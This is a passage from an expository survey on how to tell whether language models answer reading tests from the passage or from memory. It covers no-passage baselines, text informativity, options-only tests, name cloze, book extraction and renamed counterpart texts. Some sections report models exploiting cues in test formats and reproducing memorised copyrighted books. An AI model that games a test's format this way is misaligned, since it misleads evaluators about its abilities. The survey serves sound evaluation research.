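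Suppose a model that has not been given the extract from *Moby-Dick* assigns a probability of .85 to the whale and .05 to each of the other three explanations for Ahab's missing leg. Then *H* = −(.85 log₂ .85 + 3 × .05 log₂ .05) = .85, and *N* = 2^.85 = 1.8. The table compares this with the question about why Ahab calls himself "dismasted", also with invented probabilities.

| Question | Probabilities without the extract | *N* without | Probabilities with the extract | *N* with | Bits removed |
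|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did Ahab lose his leg? | .85, .05, .05, .05 | 1.80 | .97, .01, .01, .01 | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| Why does Ahab call himself "dismasted"? | .30, .25, .25, .20 | 3.96 | .85, .05, .05, .05 | 1.80 | 1.14 |

Without the extract, the model is nearly certain of its answer to the question about the leg, but all four options for the question about "dismasted" remain plausible. Adding the extract reduces uncertainty nearly twice as much for the "dismasted" question as for the leg question.

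However, *N* measures confidence, not accuracy, so a model that is almost certain of a wrong option also has an *N* close to 1. Liang's surprising story about "smile cards" would probably have this effect. Liusie and colleagues found a few questions on which the passage made their model less certain. Without the passage, the model did badly on those questions, which they attribute to passages that conflict with general knowledge. A test writer who deleted every question with a low *N* would lose some that call for careful reading.

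Three graduate students then answered RACE++ questions without the passages. They got 92% right on the 100 questions with the lowest entropy and 32% on the 100 with the highest. Having the passage raised their scores by about 70 points on the 50 questions where it most reduced the model's uncertainty, but by less than 25 points on the 50 where it reduced it least. The measure therefore identifies questions that well-educated adults, at least, can guess.

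### Text informativity

Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items with Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure that needs only right and wrong answers. Guessability is the proportion of right answers without the text, and answerability is the proportion with it. Text informativity is the difference:

text informativity = answerability − guessability

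With the earlier invented scores for people, text informativity is .90 − .60 = .30 for the question about Ahab's leg and .40 − .30 = .10 for the one about "dismasted". Like Tuinman's index, the measure is low for questions that are hard even with the text, so it helps to report guessability and answerability too.

Säuberli and Clematide used the measure to compare questions written by people with questions generated by two language models, Llama 2 and GPT-4. The texts were simplified news articles from a German course. Six German speakers answered questions on ten articles, first without the text and then with it, and the two models did the same for 50 articles. The scores count each option separately as true or false, so chance is .50 and text informativity can hardly exceed .50.

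| Who wrote the questions | Text informativity for people | For Llama 2 | For GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .294 | .216 | .267 |
| Llama 2 | .187 | .160 | .129 |
| GPT-4 | .259 | .253 | .227 |

GPT-4 answered more questions correctly than the six people did, both with and without the texts. The subtraction removes much of that advantage, so GPT-4's values are close to the human ones.

The easiest questions to guess were about well-known news events. Questions about the text itself, such as what it says about a topic, were harder to guess because several of the options could be true in reality. The six people also rated the quality of each question. Säuberli and Clematide had told them that a good question can be answered only after reading the text, but the ratings were not clearly related to guessability. Reviewers may therefore miss guessable questions that testing without the text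 would reveal.

### Only the options

The most severe version of the experiment removes the question as well as the passage, leaving only the answer options. In 2025, *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* reported such a test on five multiple-choice reading benchmarks. Language models still consistently beat the majority baseline, the score from always choosing the most common answer.

The study then tested two procedures that could explain this. In one, the model eliminates the wrong options one at a time. In the other, it infers a passage that would justify an option. Results from both closely tracked accuracy with the options alone, and the study concludes that models reach many of their answers by reasoning, not only by exploiting flaws in the test. The match is suggestive, but different methods can produce similar scores. For example, a model that tends to choose the most specific option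 might also generate a passage most easily for that option.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. Balepur and colleagues also sorted 180 pieces of reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Some of it was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options, rejected false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

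Recall could explain part of this, since a model that saw an ARC question in training might reconstruct it from the options. None of the guessed questions matched the original word for word, but Balepur and colleagues could not rule out recall. Written reasoning can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer, although the reasoning in their study passed three checks, including one for whether it mentioned cues they had planted.

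Some shallow cues are easy to remove. One question asked which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Given only the options, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked a car engine because the other three, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, all belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the bottle.

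*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) describes similar behaviour more critically. All the models it tested beat chance on ARC when given only the options, and it treats this as exploitation of the test format. Which description fits depends on what the test is for. A model that rejects an option on a science test because spiders don't eat grass is using knowledge the test should measure. On a reading test, the same reasoning is construct-irrelevant, however intelligent, because none of it comes from the passage. Evidence that models reason from the options therefore makes them look more capable, but it doesn't make their reading scores more valid.

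### Using a model to screen a test for children

Test makers could also use a model's no-passage answers to find weak questions in tests for people. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* tries this on 79 questions about 12 passages from PIRLS, an international reading test for children aged about ten. The preprint calls the method a "crude AI-equivalent" of giving children the questions without the passages, and recommends that test makers use it routinely while writing and reviewing questions.

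A language model knows far more than a ten-year-old, which is a problem for this method. The model may answer a question about volcanoes that hardly any child could answer without the passage, and it may recall a passage that someone has posted online. Liusie and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, which did not account for differences in how much candidates know.

Even among adults, one test-taker's guesses do not predict another's well. Säuberli and Clematide measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. GPT-4's agreement with the six people averaged .72 with the texts and .19 without them. Without the texts, the people agreed with each other even less (.14). The figures without the texts are rough because each person guessed at only a third of the questions.

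A model's failure to answer a question without the passage is therefore more informative than its success. If a strong model fails, children probably can't answer the question from general knowledge either, provided that the model actually attempted an answer. Llama 2 often replied to Säuberli and Clematide that it was difficult to say without seeing the text, so they compared the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" instead. If the model succeeds, test makers still need to try the question on children before discarding it.

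This difficulty does not arise when the test-taker is a language model, because researchers can test the same model with and without the passage. They need to repeat the no-passage test for each new model, because its training data may include more about the passage.

### What a high score shows

If a model answers 90% of the questions about *Moby-Dick* correctly without an extract, most of the questions evidently do not require one. Inferring that the model also ignores the extract when it has one would repeat the mistake that Freedle and Kostin identified in the debate about the SAT.

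Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this inference on a simpler task. In natural language inference (NLI), a model gets two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or does neither. Writers of these tests leave cues to the answer in the second sentence. The model RoBERTa, trained on the second sentences alone, chose the right label for 70% of the examples in one collection, compared with 91% for a version trained on both sentences.

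Srikanth and Rudinger picked examples that a simple model or the version given only the second sentence had labelled correctly, and rewrote the first sentence so that the right label changed. In one example, the first sentence describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the second says that she is riding her ox in a desert. They rewrote the first sentence to say that the ox carries her through the Sahara, which made the second sentence true. A model that relied on the second sentence alone would have given the same answer as before.

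The version trained on both sentences usually changed its answer correctly. The 600 edited examples covered eight kinds of change, and its accuracy was between 75% and 90% on seven kinds but only 42% on the eighth, where an open statement became true. Srikanth and Rudinger call tests with part of the input missing "agnostic warning signs", because they show that a model might ignore that part when given the full input, but not that it does. The 42% accuracy suggests that the warning is sometimes justified.

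*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of language models that judge why an AI agent failed, makes the same distinction and points out that the difference between two accuracies equals gains minus losses. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without the passages and 80 with them, it may have gained 20 and lost none, or gained 35 and lost 15. Text informativity is .20 in both cases, but 15 losses would mean that the passages had changed many answers that were already right, which cannot happen if the model ignores them. Comparing the two runs question by question reveals more than comparing the averages.

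A high no-passage score also doesn't show that the model lacks understanding, only that the test is a poor way to measure it. A professor who has taught *Moby-Dick* for thirty years would get 90% without the extract too, even though she can understand it.

Suppose someone who understands the extract gets 95% of the questions right. If a model scores 25% without the extract, a right answer is 3.8 times as likely with comprehension as without it (.95/.25). If it scores 90% without the extract, the ratio is 1.06, and a right answer is almost no evidence of comprehension. Many otherwise good questions about a text as familiar as *Moby-Dick* may be of little use for this reason.

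### What a low score shows

A low score without the passage rules out some ways of answering a test without understanding, but not all. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built an extreme example in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They made three copies of every sentence pair in a natural language inference (NLI) test and gave each copy a different label. They then replaced the first sentence of each copy with the label itself, such as "Contradiction". A model given only the second sentence cannot beat chance, because the same sentence appears with all three labels, but a model given both can get every answer right by copying the first.

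Ordinary tests contain subtler patterns of this kind. Feng and colleagues trained one model on the second sentences and another on the second sentences plus the last noun of the first. The noun raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the second model solved 15% of the examples that had seemed impossible without the first sentence. One such noun was "camera". In similar training examples, children in front of a camera were smiling, so a second sentence about a child crying was labeled "contradiction".

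Questions in SQuAD, a reading test, require the accompanying paragraph, but a model can answer many of them by matching patterns between the paragraph and the question. Kaushik and Lipton called the test unusually carefully designed after their network scored 4% without the real paragraphs. Sugawara and colleagues later replaced every word in the paragraphs and questions with a code for its part of speech, so that "statue" might become "noun6". BERT trained on the coded text still scored 61.2%, compared with 91.5% on the original.

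A test may also require only a small part of the passage. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, used transcripts of speeches and asked a model whether each speaker was for or against a proposal. Because the collection has speeches on both sides of every topic, the model could not infer the answer from the question alone, and it scored exactly 50% without the transcripts. But with only the first fifth of each transcript it scored 64.5%, almost the same as the 65.0% it scored with as much of the speech as it could take in.

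Finally, testing a model without the text may understate how much of the text it can recall. Balepur and colleagues describe their options-only scores as a lower bound, because other prompts might produce higher ones. An informal test from February 2026 shows why this matters for familiar books. In a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, opened by HellsMaddy (2026), a user called ck_one reported giving the model the first four Harry Potter books, asking for every spell, and getting 49 of the 50 on a reference list.

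Other users objected that many websites list the spells. When ck_one tried again without the books or web search, the model missed about 15. On these figures, it could produce roughly 35 spells from memory, and having the books added about 14. The one spell it missed with the books was "Slugulus Eructo", a name that appears on fan sites but not in the books. A model that was only reciting a website would probably have included it.

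However, the run without the books is weak evidence of how much the model knew. Another user got 42 spells without the books and a third got 130, though these lists may cover more books or include mistakes. One user suggested that the books could make the model more likely to reproduce lists of spells from its training data. In that case, some of the 14 extra spells also came from recall. Several users proposed replacing the spell names in the books with invented ones, so that any real name in the answer would have come from the model's memory.

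## Measuring how well a model already knows a text

The Hacker News users who asked Claude for Harry Potter spells never established how many Claude already knew. Most developers do not publish their training data, so an evaluator usually can't check whether it includes a particular book. But an evaluator can measure how familiar the model is with the book by asking for things that are hard to supply without knowing it, such as a missing name, the exact next sentence or a fact about the plot, and scoring the answers.

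### Name cloze

In a cloze test, people fill a gap in a text. In name cloze, the gap is a character's name, and the surrounding passage gives no clue to it. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) used name cloze to find out which novels ChatGPT and GPT-4 knew.

"Speak, Memory" (Chang et al., 2023) tests how well a model knows a book by having it guess missing character names. The researchers used software to search 571 works of fiction for passages of 40 to 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) that contained one character's name and no other names of any kind. They drew 100 of these passages at random from each book and blanked out the name. The prompt stated that the model had seen the passage in training, included two solved examples and required a one-word guess. A book's score is the percentage of its 100 names that the model got right.

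In one passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, a novel about an Igbo village in Nigeria, somebody "and his family went to the farm with baskets of seedyams" after heavy rain and started planting. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo". One of the researchers tried the test using only the passages and got every name wrong. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the collection, would be right 0.6% of the time.

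| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *Moby-Dick* | 59% | 22% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% |

Scores like these were rare. GPT-4 averaged 24% on novels from before 1923 and on science fiction and fantasy, but only 2.6% on Pulitzer Prize nominees and 2.0% on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. *Remember to Forget* (Zhang, Seminck and Amsili, 2024) tested several freely available models on the same passages, and all averaged below 1%. With 100 passages per book, the scores are imprecise. Five right answers could reflect a true rate of about 2% to 11%. Name cloze can therefore separate *Moby-Dick* from an unknown novel but can't rank two obscure ones.

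Neither baseline shows how well a widely read guesser would do without having seen the passage. Such a guesser might name Okonkwo from a mention of yams, because yams suggest West Africa and Okonkwo is one of the best-known characters in African fiction. When GPT-4 and ChatGPT guessed wrong, names from books they knew well came up almost four times as often as names from books they hardly knew. A model that favors names from books it knows well will sometimes be right about a famous book by luck. Zhang and colleagues also noticed words such as "Quidditch" and "Muggles" in the Harry Potter passages. The software had left these words in because they are not names of people or places, but they identify the series, so a model can guess "Harry" without recalling the sentence.

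A high score on name cloze doesn't show that the model trained on the whole book either. Zhang and colleagues studied Olmo, a model with public training data, and found that online excerpts can produce some success at the task even when the full text is absent from the data. Chang and colleagues searched the web for random ten-word strings from copyrighted novels and found many on Goodreads, a book review site, and on study sites such as Quizlet and LitCharts. Whether the model trained on the full text matters in a copyright case, where the question may be whether a company copied the book. It matters less for a reading test, because a model that learned about a novel from study guides can still answer questions about it without reading the passage.

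### Extracting the exact words

A stricter test, called extraction, gives the model some of the text and checks whether it continues in the author's own words. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied it to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Anyone can download these models' weights, so the researchers could calculate how likely each model was to produce a book's exact words, instead of generating thousands of samples and looking for a match.

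They took 100 tokens from the start of a book, using the first 50 as the prompt and the other 50 as the target. Then they moved forward ten characters and did the same again, all the way to the end. The probability of producing a target exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given all the text before it:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

This number is tiny unless the model is confident almost everywhere. If each token has a probability of .90, *p* is .90⁵⁰, or about .005. The researchers counted a target as extracted if *p* was at least .001, which takes an average of about .87 per token (strictly, a geometric mean). A book's coverage is then

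coverage = characters inside at least one extracted target / all characters in the book

As a check, they ran the procedure on a 2025 novel, too recent to be in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no target came near .001.

The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, at two higher thresholds. All three models were trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that includes both novels.

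| Model | Harry Potter, *p* ≥ .01 | Harry Potter, *p* ≥ .50 | *Sandman Slim*, *p* ≥ .01 | *Sandman Slim*, *p* ≥ .50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the original threshold of .001, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Harry Potter reached about 96%. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. But for most of the 200 books, its coverage was below 2%. An average over a large collection hides this contrast. The model had memorised only about 0.6% of random sequences from Books3 but practically all of *1984*.

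Companies that sell access to their models usually keep these probabilities private, so researchers have to compare the generated text with the book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked for the rest. They looked for runs of words that were identical in the output and the book, joined runs that were only a few words apart, and kept a joined passage only if at least 100 of its words matched. The score is the number of matching words in these passages divided by the length of the book.

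| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These figures can't be used to rank the models by memory, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed from model to model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% reflects where it stopped, not how much it had memorized. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less.

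In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show that a low score can greatly underestimate how much of a text a model has stored. They prompted models with plot summaries of 81 copyrighted books and counted every word of a book that appeared in a matching run of at least five words. Across 100 outputs for each excerpt, the ordinary version of GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of a book, and its longest run was 26 words. After fine-tuning (further training), GPT-4o and two other models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with runs of more than 460 words. Those books were not in the fine-tuning data, so the models must have stored the text beforehand.

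### How long a match has to be

The three studies set very different standards for a match. The ordinary GPT-4o's output would probably score zero under Ahmed and colleagues' rule, because it contained no matching run of more than 26 words. Even when models were fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the words Liu and colleagues counted were in runs of five to nine words, and some phrases of that length occur in many books. Liu and colleagues compared the books with unrelated writing and concluded that chance explained only a small part of their results. Even so, 50% coverage by their measure means much less than 50% by Ahmed and colleagues' measure.

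In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose a general solution, which is to run the same procedure on similar text the model can't have seen. They gave OLMo 2 the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued each passage exactly. Half the passages came from articles in its training data and half from articles dated after its training.

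| Length of continuation | Exact matches, articles seen in training | Exact matches, later articles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.7% | 0.04% |

With ten tokens, the later articles produced matches about a quarter as often as the articles in the training data. The model could not have memorised the later articles, so their matches must come from predictable prose. With 50 tokens, such matches nearly disappear.

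The paper lists the name-cloze study among those that rely on short matches without such a comparison. The criticism is fair. Chang and colleagues did report two baselines, a researcher guessing from the passage alone and the constant answer "Mary", but neither shows how well a model would score if it had read thousands of other novels but not the one being tested. Newly published novels, ideally by the same authors, would make a better baseline. If GPT-4 correctly filled 5% of the blanks in a novel published after its training, a score of 5% on an older novel would not indicate familiarity.

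Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired books in this way to study extraction. They matched *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author. Their threshold was the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any 50-token stretch of the later book, excluding quotations from older works. Stretches covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had probabilities above that threshold, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Most of the text that the model had detectably memorised would therefore be very unlikely to appear in its ordinary output.

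### Knowing the story without the words

*Sandman Slim* looks unfamiliar by any measure of exact wording. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an attempt to generate the novel from its first few sentences, using the procedure that had worked for Harry Potter. None of the output came close to the real text, but it included the hero's name, James Stark, and his nickname, Sandman Slim, neither of which was in the prompt. The names show that the model had connected the opening with the right book, though not that it knew the plot.

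In *COPYBENCH*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) separately measured how well models knew the exact wording and the contents of the same 16 copyrighted novels. To test wording, they gave a model 200 words from a novel and counted how often its continuation nearly matched the next 50. To test knowledge of the contents, they asked 589 questions without showing the passage or any answer options, and scored the model's short written answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct answers.

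| Model | Near-exact continuations | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained to follow instructions | 0.2% | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 41.9 |

Training Llama 3 70B to follow instructions reduced its near-exact continuations by 98% but its recall of facts by only 24%. An evaluator who looked only at exact wording would conclude that the instruction-trained model knew the novels no better than the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and that GPT-4 Turbo hardly knew them either. An earlier version of GPT-4 wrote the recall questions, which may favour GPT-4 Turbo, and some answers may be guessable. Neither problem easily explains why further training reduced the same model's exact-wording score so much more than its recall score.

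Translation separates wording from content even more sharply. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated passages from 20 English novels into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they found no published translations of the books. The exact wording was therefore new to every model. GPT-4o still named the book and its author for 69% of the passages, but it filled in a missing character's name only 6% of the time. Some passages in the first task contained characters' names, which made the book easier to recognise. Even so, an evaluator using name cloze on these translations would have rated most of the books as unfamiliar to GPT-4o, even though it could identify them.

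A failed extraction therefore does not show that a text is unfamiliar to the model. The model may know the story but not the exact wording, or it may refuse to recite the text. The prompt may also be too short. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens, its coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5%. With 800 tokens, it was nearly 80%.

Knowledge of the story is usually a greater threat to a reading test than memory of the exact wording. A model can say how Ahab lost his leg without knowing a single sentence of *Moby-Dick* by heart. Exact memory matters more for questions about details that summaries leave out, such as what a minor character says in chapter 40.

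### Choosing texts for a test

An evaluator who wants unfamiliar texts can reject any text on which the model scores well by one of these measures. Keeping a text because the model scores badly is riskier, since each measure misses some kinds of knowledge. The most relevant check is to ask the model the test's own questions without the passage. If it answers correctly, name cloze and extraction help show whether the answer came from knowledge of the book or from a guess or general knowledge.

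A web search is an easier first filter. For books published before 1928, Chang and colleagues found a correlation of .74 between GPT-4's name-cloze score and the number of Google results for ten-word strings from the book. For later books, the correlation was only .37. Ma, Domingo and colleagues, in *Memorization*, likewise found that popular books were easier to extract from Llama 3 70B.

Evaluators also need to measure familiarity separately for each model, because the amount of a book that models can reproduce can differ greatly. Liu and colleagues compared three models from different companies and found that the books each could reproduce most of were largely the same, with correlations of at least .90. But Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49%, compared with 4% for DeepSeek 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size.

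### Comparing familiar books with unfamiliar ones

An evaluator can keep familiar books in the test and check whether the model does better on them than on others. *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2024) tests how well Llama 3 identifies who is speaking in a novel, and reports a memorisation score for each book alongside the model's accuracy on that book. If accuracy rises with familiarity, some of the right answers may come from recall.

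Chang and colleagues compared the tenth of their books with the highest name-cloze scores and the tenth with the lowest. In one task, the model read a 250-word passage and estimated the year the book was first published. GPT-4 was wrong by an average of 0.6 years on the familiar books and 14.5 years on the unfamiliar ones. The task is meant to require inference from the passage's language and contents, such as a mention of aeroplanes, but the small error on the familiar books suggests that GPT-4 recognised them and remembered their dates.

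The second task was to estimate how much time passes in the story during the passage. A model can't easily recall the answer, because study guides do not list how much time each page covers. GPT-4's estimates correlated with human judgements at .50 for the most familiar tenth of books and .27 for the least familiar tenth, but this difference was not statistically significant. For the top and bottom fifths, the correlations were almost identical, at .47 and .46. Familiarity helped greatly with well-known facts about a book but had no clear effect when the answer had to come from the passage. The second finding is weaker than the first, because with about 57 books in each tenth, only a gap of around .3 would have been significant. The experiment could have missed a real effect of moderate size.

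A gap in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because familiar books differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways. Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity explains both why it appears widely on the web and why a model remembers it. Popular books may also have clearer prose or simpler plots, which would make their passages easier for any reader. The familiar group in their study included many nineteenth-century classics, whose style may be easier to date than a 1985 novel's. Teachers have written thousands of questions about famous books, so a test on them is more likely to suffer from item contamination.

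Human readers can help estimate how much of the gap arises because the familiar passages are easier. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly about passages from familiar books and 75% about passages from unfamiliar ones. People who have read none of the books score 80% and 72% with the same passages in front of them. The familiar passages are then 8 points easier for people, which leaves 7 of the model's 15 points to explain. This subtraction assumes that the familiar passages are easier for the model by the same amount, which is doubtful when either score is close to 100%.

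Some of the remaining 7 points may not come from recall of the books. People who write about famous novels also write about their settings, so a model may know more about the background of the familiar passages.

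## Replacing the names and numbers in a familiar text

Comparing famous books with obscure ones can't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the books also differ in style and difficulty. A paired design instead compares a familiar text with a fictitious counterpart, which is an altered copy of the same text. The evaluator keeps the sentences, the questions and the steps that lead to each answer, and changes only the names, places, dates and numbers, because a model's memory of the text is most likely to be tied to these details.

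In a counterpart of the *Moby-Dick* scene, a Captain Torvel might offer his crew a gold coin for sighting a white whale called Old Hannah.

| Question | Answer in the original | Answer in the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Which whale "dismasted" the captain? | Moby Dick | Old Hannah |
| How many dollars is the coin worth? | 16 | 23 |
| What did the captain lose? | A leg | A leg |

A model that reads the counterpart and answers "Moby Dick" or "16" has evidently used its memory. The answer "a leg" doesn't show whether the model used its memory or the text, because the two agree. If a model does as well on the counterpart as on the original, recall probably contributed little to its score on the original. If it does worse, recall is one of several possible explanations.

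### Stories with new names

An appendix to *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early trial of the idea. The researchers had trained GPT-3 to summarise novels by summarising short sections and then summarising the summaries. People who checked the summaries noticed facts that were not in the passages. One summary used the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter, and another put characters from the *Hunger Games* trilogy into its prequel. Wu and colleagues then gave the model a version of Harry Potter in which many characters had new names, including the villain Voldemort, whom other characters are afraid to name and call "you-know-who". The model still changed "you-know-who" to his original name, "Voldemort".

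This is a single observation, with no count of how often it happened, but it is hard to explain without recall because the text gave Voldemort a different name. It also shows a weakness in the method, because the researchers changed the name but left a nickname that identifies the character just as well.

*WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) replaced names more systematically. In the test, a model must identify who committed the crime in a mystery from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. Gupta assumed that most of the stories, and notes about them, were in the models' training data. Each story had five versions. One kept the original names, one gave every character a different name, and the others used names from Harry Potter, Hollywood or Bollywood. Gupta tested three OpenAI models with four styles of prompt, using the most common of ten answers each time.

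GPT-4 Turbo was right 83.5% of the time overall, GPT-4o 82.7% and the smaller GPT-4o mini 74.1%. Accuracy dropped noticeably when every character had a different name. Gupta's abstract singles out famous names as harmful, but the results section reports that accuracy rose with them. The text gives no percentages for the separate versions. If the results section is right, some of the earlier drop had nothing to do with memory of the plot. Calling a suspect Hermione can't help a model recall who is guilty in a Sherlock Holmes story, but it may make the suspect easier to keep track of.

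Automatic replacement also produced some strange texts. In one altered copy of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, Sherlock Holmes has become "Platform Beasts", but the copy keeps the book's title and names Conan Doyle as the author. A model could therefore recognise the book even if it found the characters confusing. It could then use recall to identify the culprit correctly, by remembering which character is guilty, working out who plays that part in the altered copy and giving the new name.

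In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) gave Chinese names to the main characters in television scripts, films and novels. In a separate test with 200 excerpts, Chinese names had hidden the source from models better than placeholders or other English names. Their results table covers six tasks, four of which appear here. Each cell gives the score with the original names, then the score with the new ones.

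| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say who is speaking in a television scene | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Find mentions of the criminal in *CSI* | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Judge a character's personality in a novel | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |
| Answer questions about scenes from *Friends* | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |

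The largest losses are on a task whose answers are names. The model is given dialogue without speaker labels and has to identify who speaks each line. A fan of *Friends* can pick out Phoebe by her odd remarks, but someone meeting the six friends for the first time often can't tell which of them is talking, however well they follow the scene. Much of the loss therefore occurs because the task requires knowing the series. Jiang and Ferraro gave the models short descriptions of the characters, but this made little difference. On the questions about *Friends* scenes, the task most like an ordinary reading test, the models lost only 2.8 to 5.7 points.

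Three graduate students answered 100 of the questions with the original names and then with the new ones. Two had never watched the series, and accuracy rose by 0.9 points for one and fell by 2.7 for the other. The third, who knew the series, lost 7.2 points, though the main text of the study gives the largest change as 2.2. Recall would explain the larger loss for the student who knew the series, but one person is very little evidence. Practice on the original version may also have raised all three students' scores on the renamed one.

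### Why the questions have to match

Some earlier tests compared familiar and invented material without pairing the two. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) criticise one of these, CofCA, which asked one set of questions about real documents and a different set about invented ones. As with famous and obscure books, a difference in scores could come from harder questions rather than from the model no longer being able to rely on memory. Because the questions about invented documents have no matching originals, the evaluator also can't check whether a wrong answer is the original answer recalled from memory. Other tests had a model rewrite the passages, which can move the evidence or change how many steps an answer takes.

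MemoReason keeps the questions and sentences fixed. Its authors took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, and wrote 12 questions on each, for a total of 1,200. The 12 questions combine four types with three classes of answer. An extractive question asks for something the document states outright, an arithmetic question needs a calculation, a temporal question involves dates or ages, and an inference question calls for some other kind of reasoning. The three classes of answer are:

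- variant, where the right answer changes along with the names and numbers
- invariant, where the right answer stays the same
- refusal, where the document does not contain the answer and the model should say so

Each document has ten fictitious counterparts, so there are 12,000 pairs of questions. The researchers wrote rules for each document because replacing words at random would produce nonsense, such as 14 casualties made up of 30 injured and 2 dead. Numbers that add up to a total must still do so, events must stay in order, and a person's age must stay within a plausible range. A program then chose new numbers that satisfied the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 invented the names, and the researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure they didn't belong to anything real. If a country is renamed, the name for its people changes to match.

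Claude also drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking them. They changed almost half of the questions and answers and toned down descriptions that would identify the original, such as "the greatest sprinter". A model taking the test receives one document and one question, with an instruction to use only the document.

### Three ways to score the pairs

The paired difference for one question is

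Δ = *F* − *R*

where *R* is 1 if the model answers correctly about the real document and 0 if not, and *F* is the proportion of the ten counterparts on which it answers correctly. A model that is right about the real document and about eight of the ten counterparts gets .8 − 1 = −.2. The average of Δ over all the questions is the change in accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67% on the real documents and 92.30% on the counterparts, so its average paired difference is −3.37 points.

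The error ratio compares mistakes instead of right answers:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on counterparts) / (1 − accuracy on real documents)

For Claude this is (1 − .9230)/(1 − .9567) = .0770/.0433 = 1.78, which means that it made 78% more errors on the counterparts.

The shortcut rate covers only questions whose answers change. When a model gets one of these wrong on a counterpart, the researchers check whether it gave the answer for the real document. If it did, the model may have recalled the answer instead of reasoning. Claude's rate is 2.01% on reasoning questions, which are all the types except extractive.

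Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models. The fifth column below gives the average paired difference for reasoning questions with variant answers.

| Model | Real | Counterparts | Error ratio | Reasoning, variant answers | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 1.78 | −7.8 | 2.01% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 1.53 | −8.0 | 1.33% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 1.36 | −6.6 | 1.18% |
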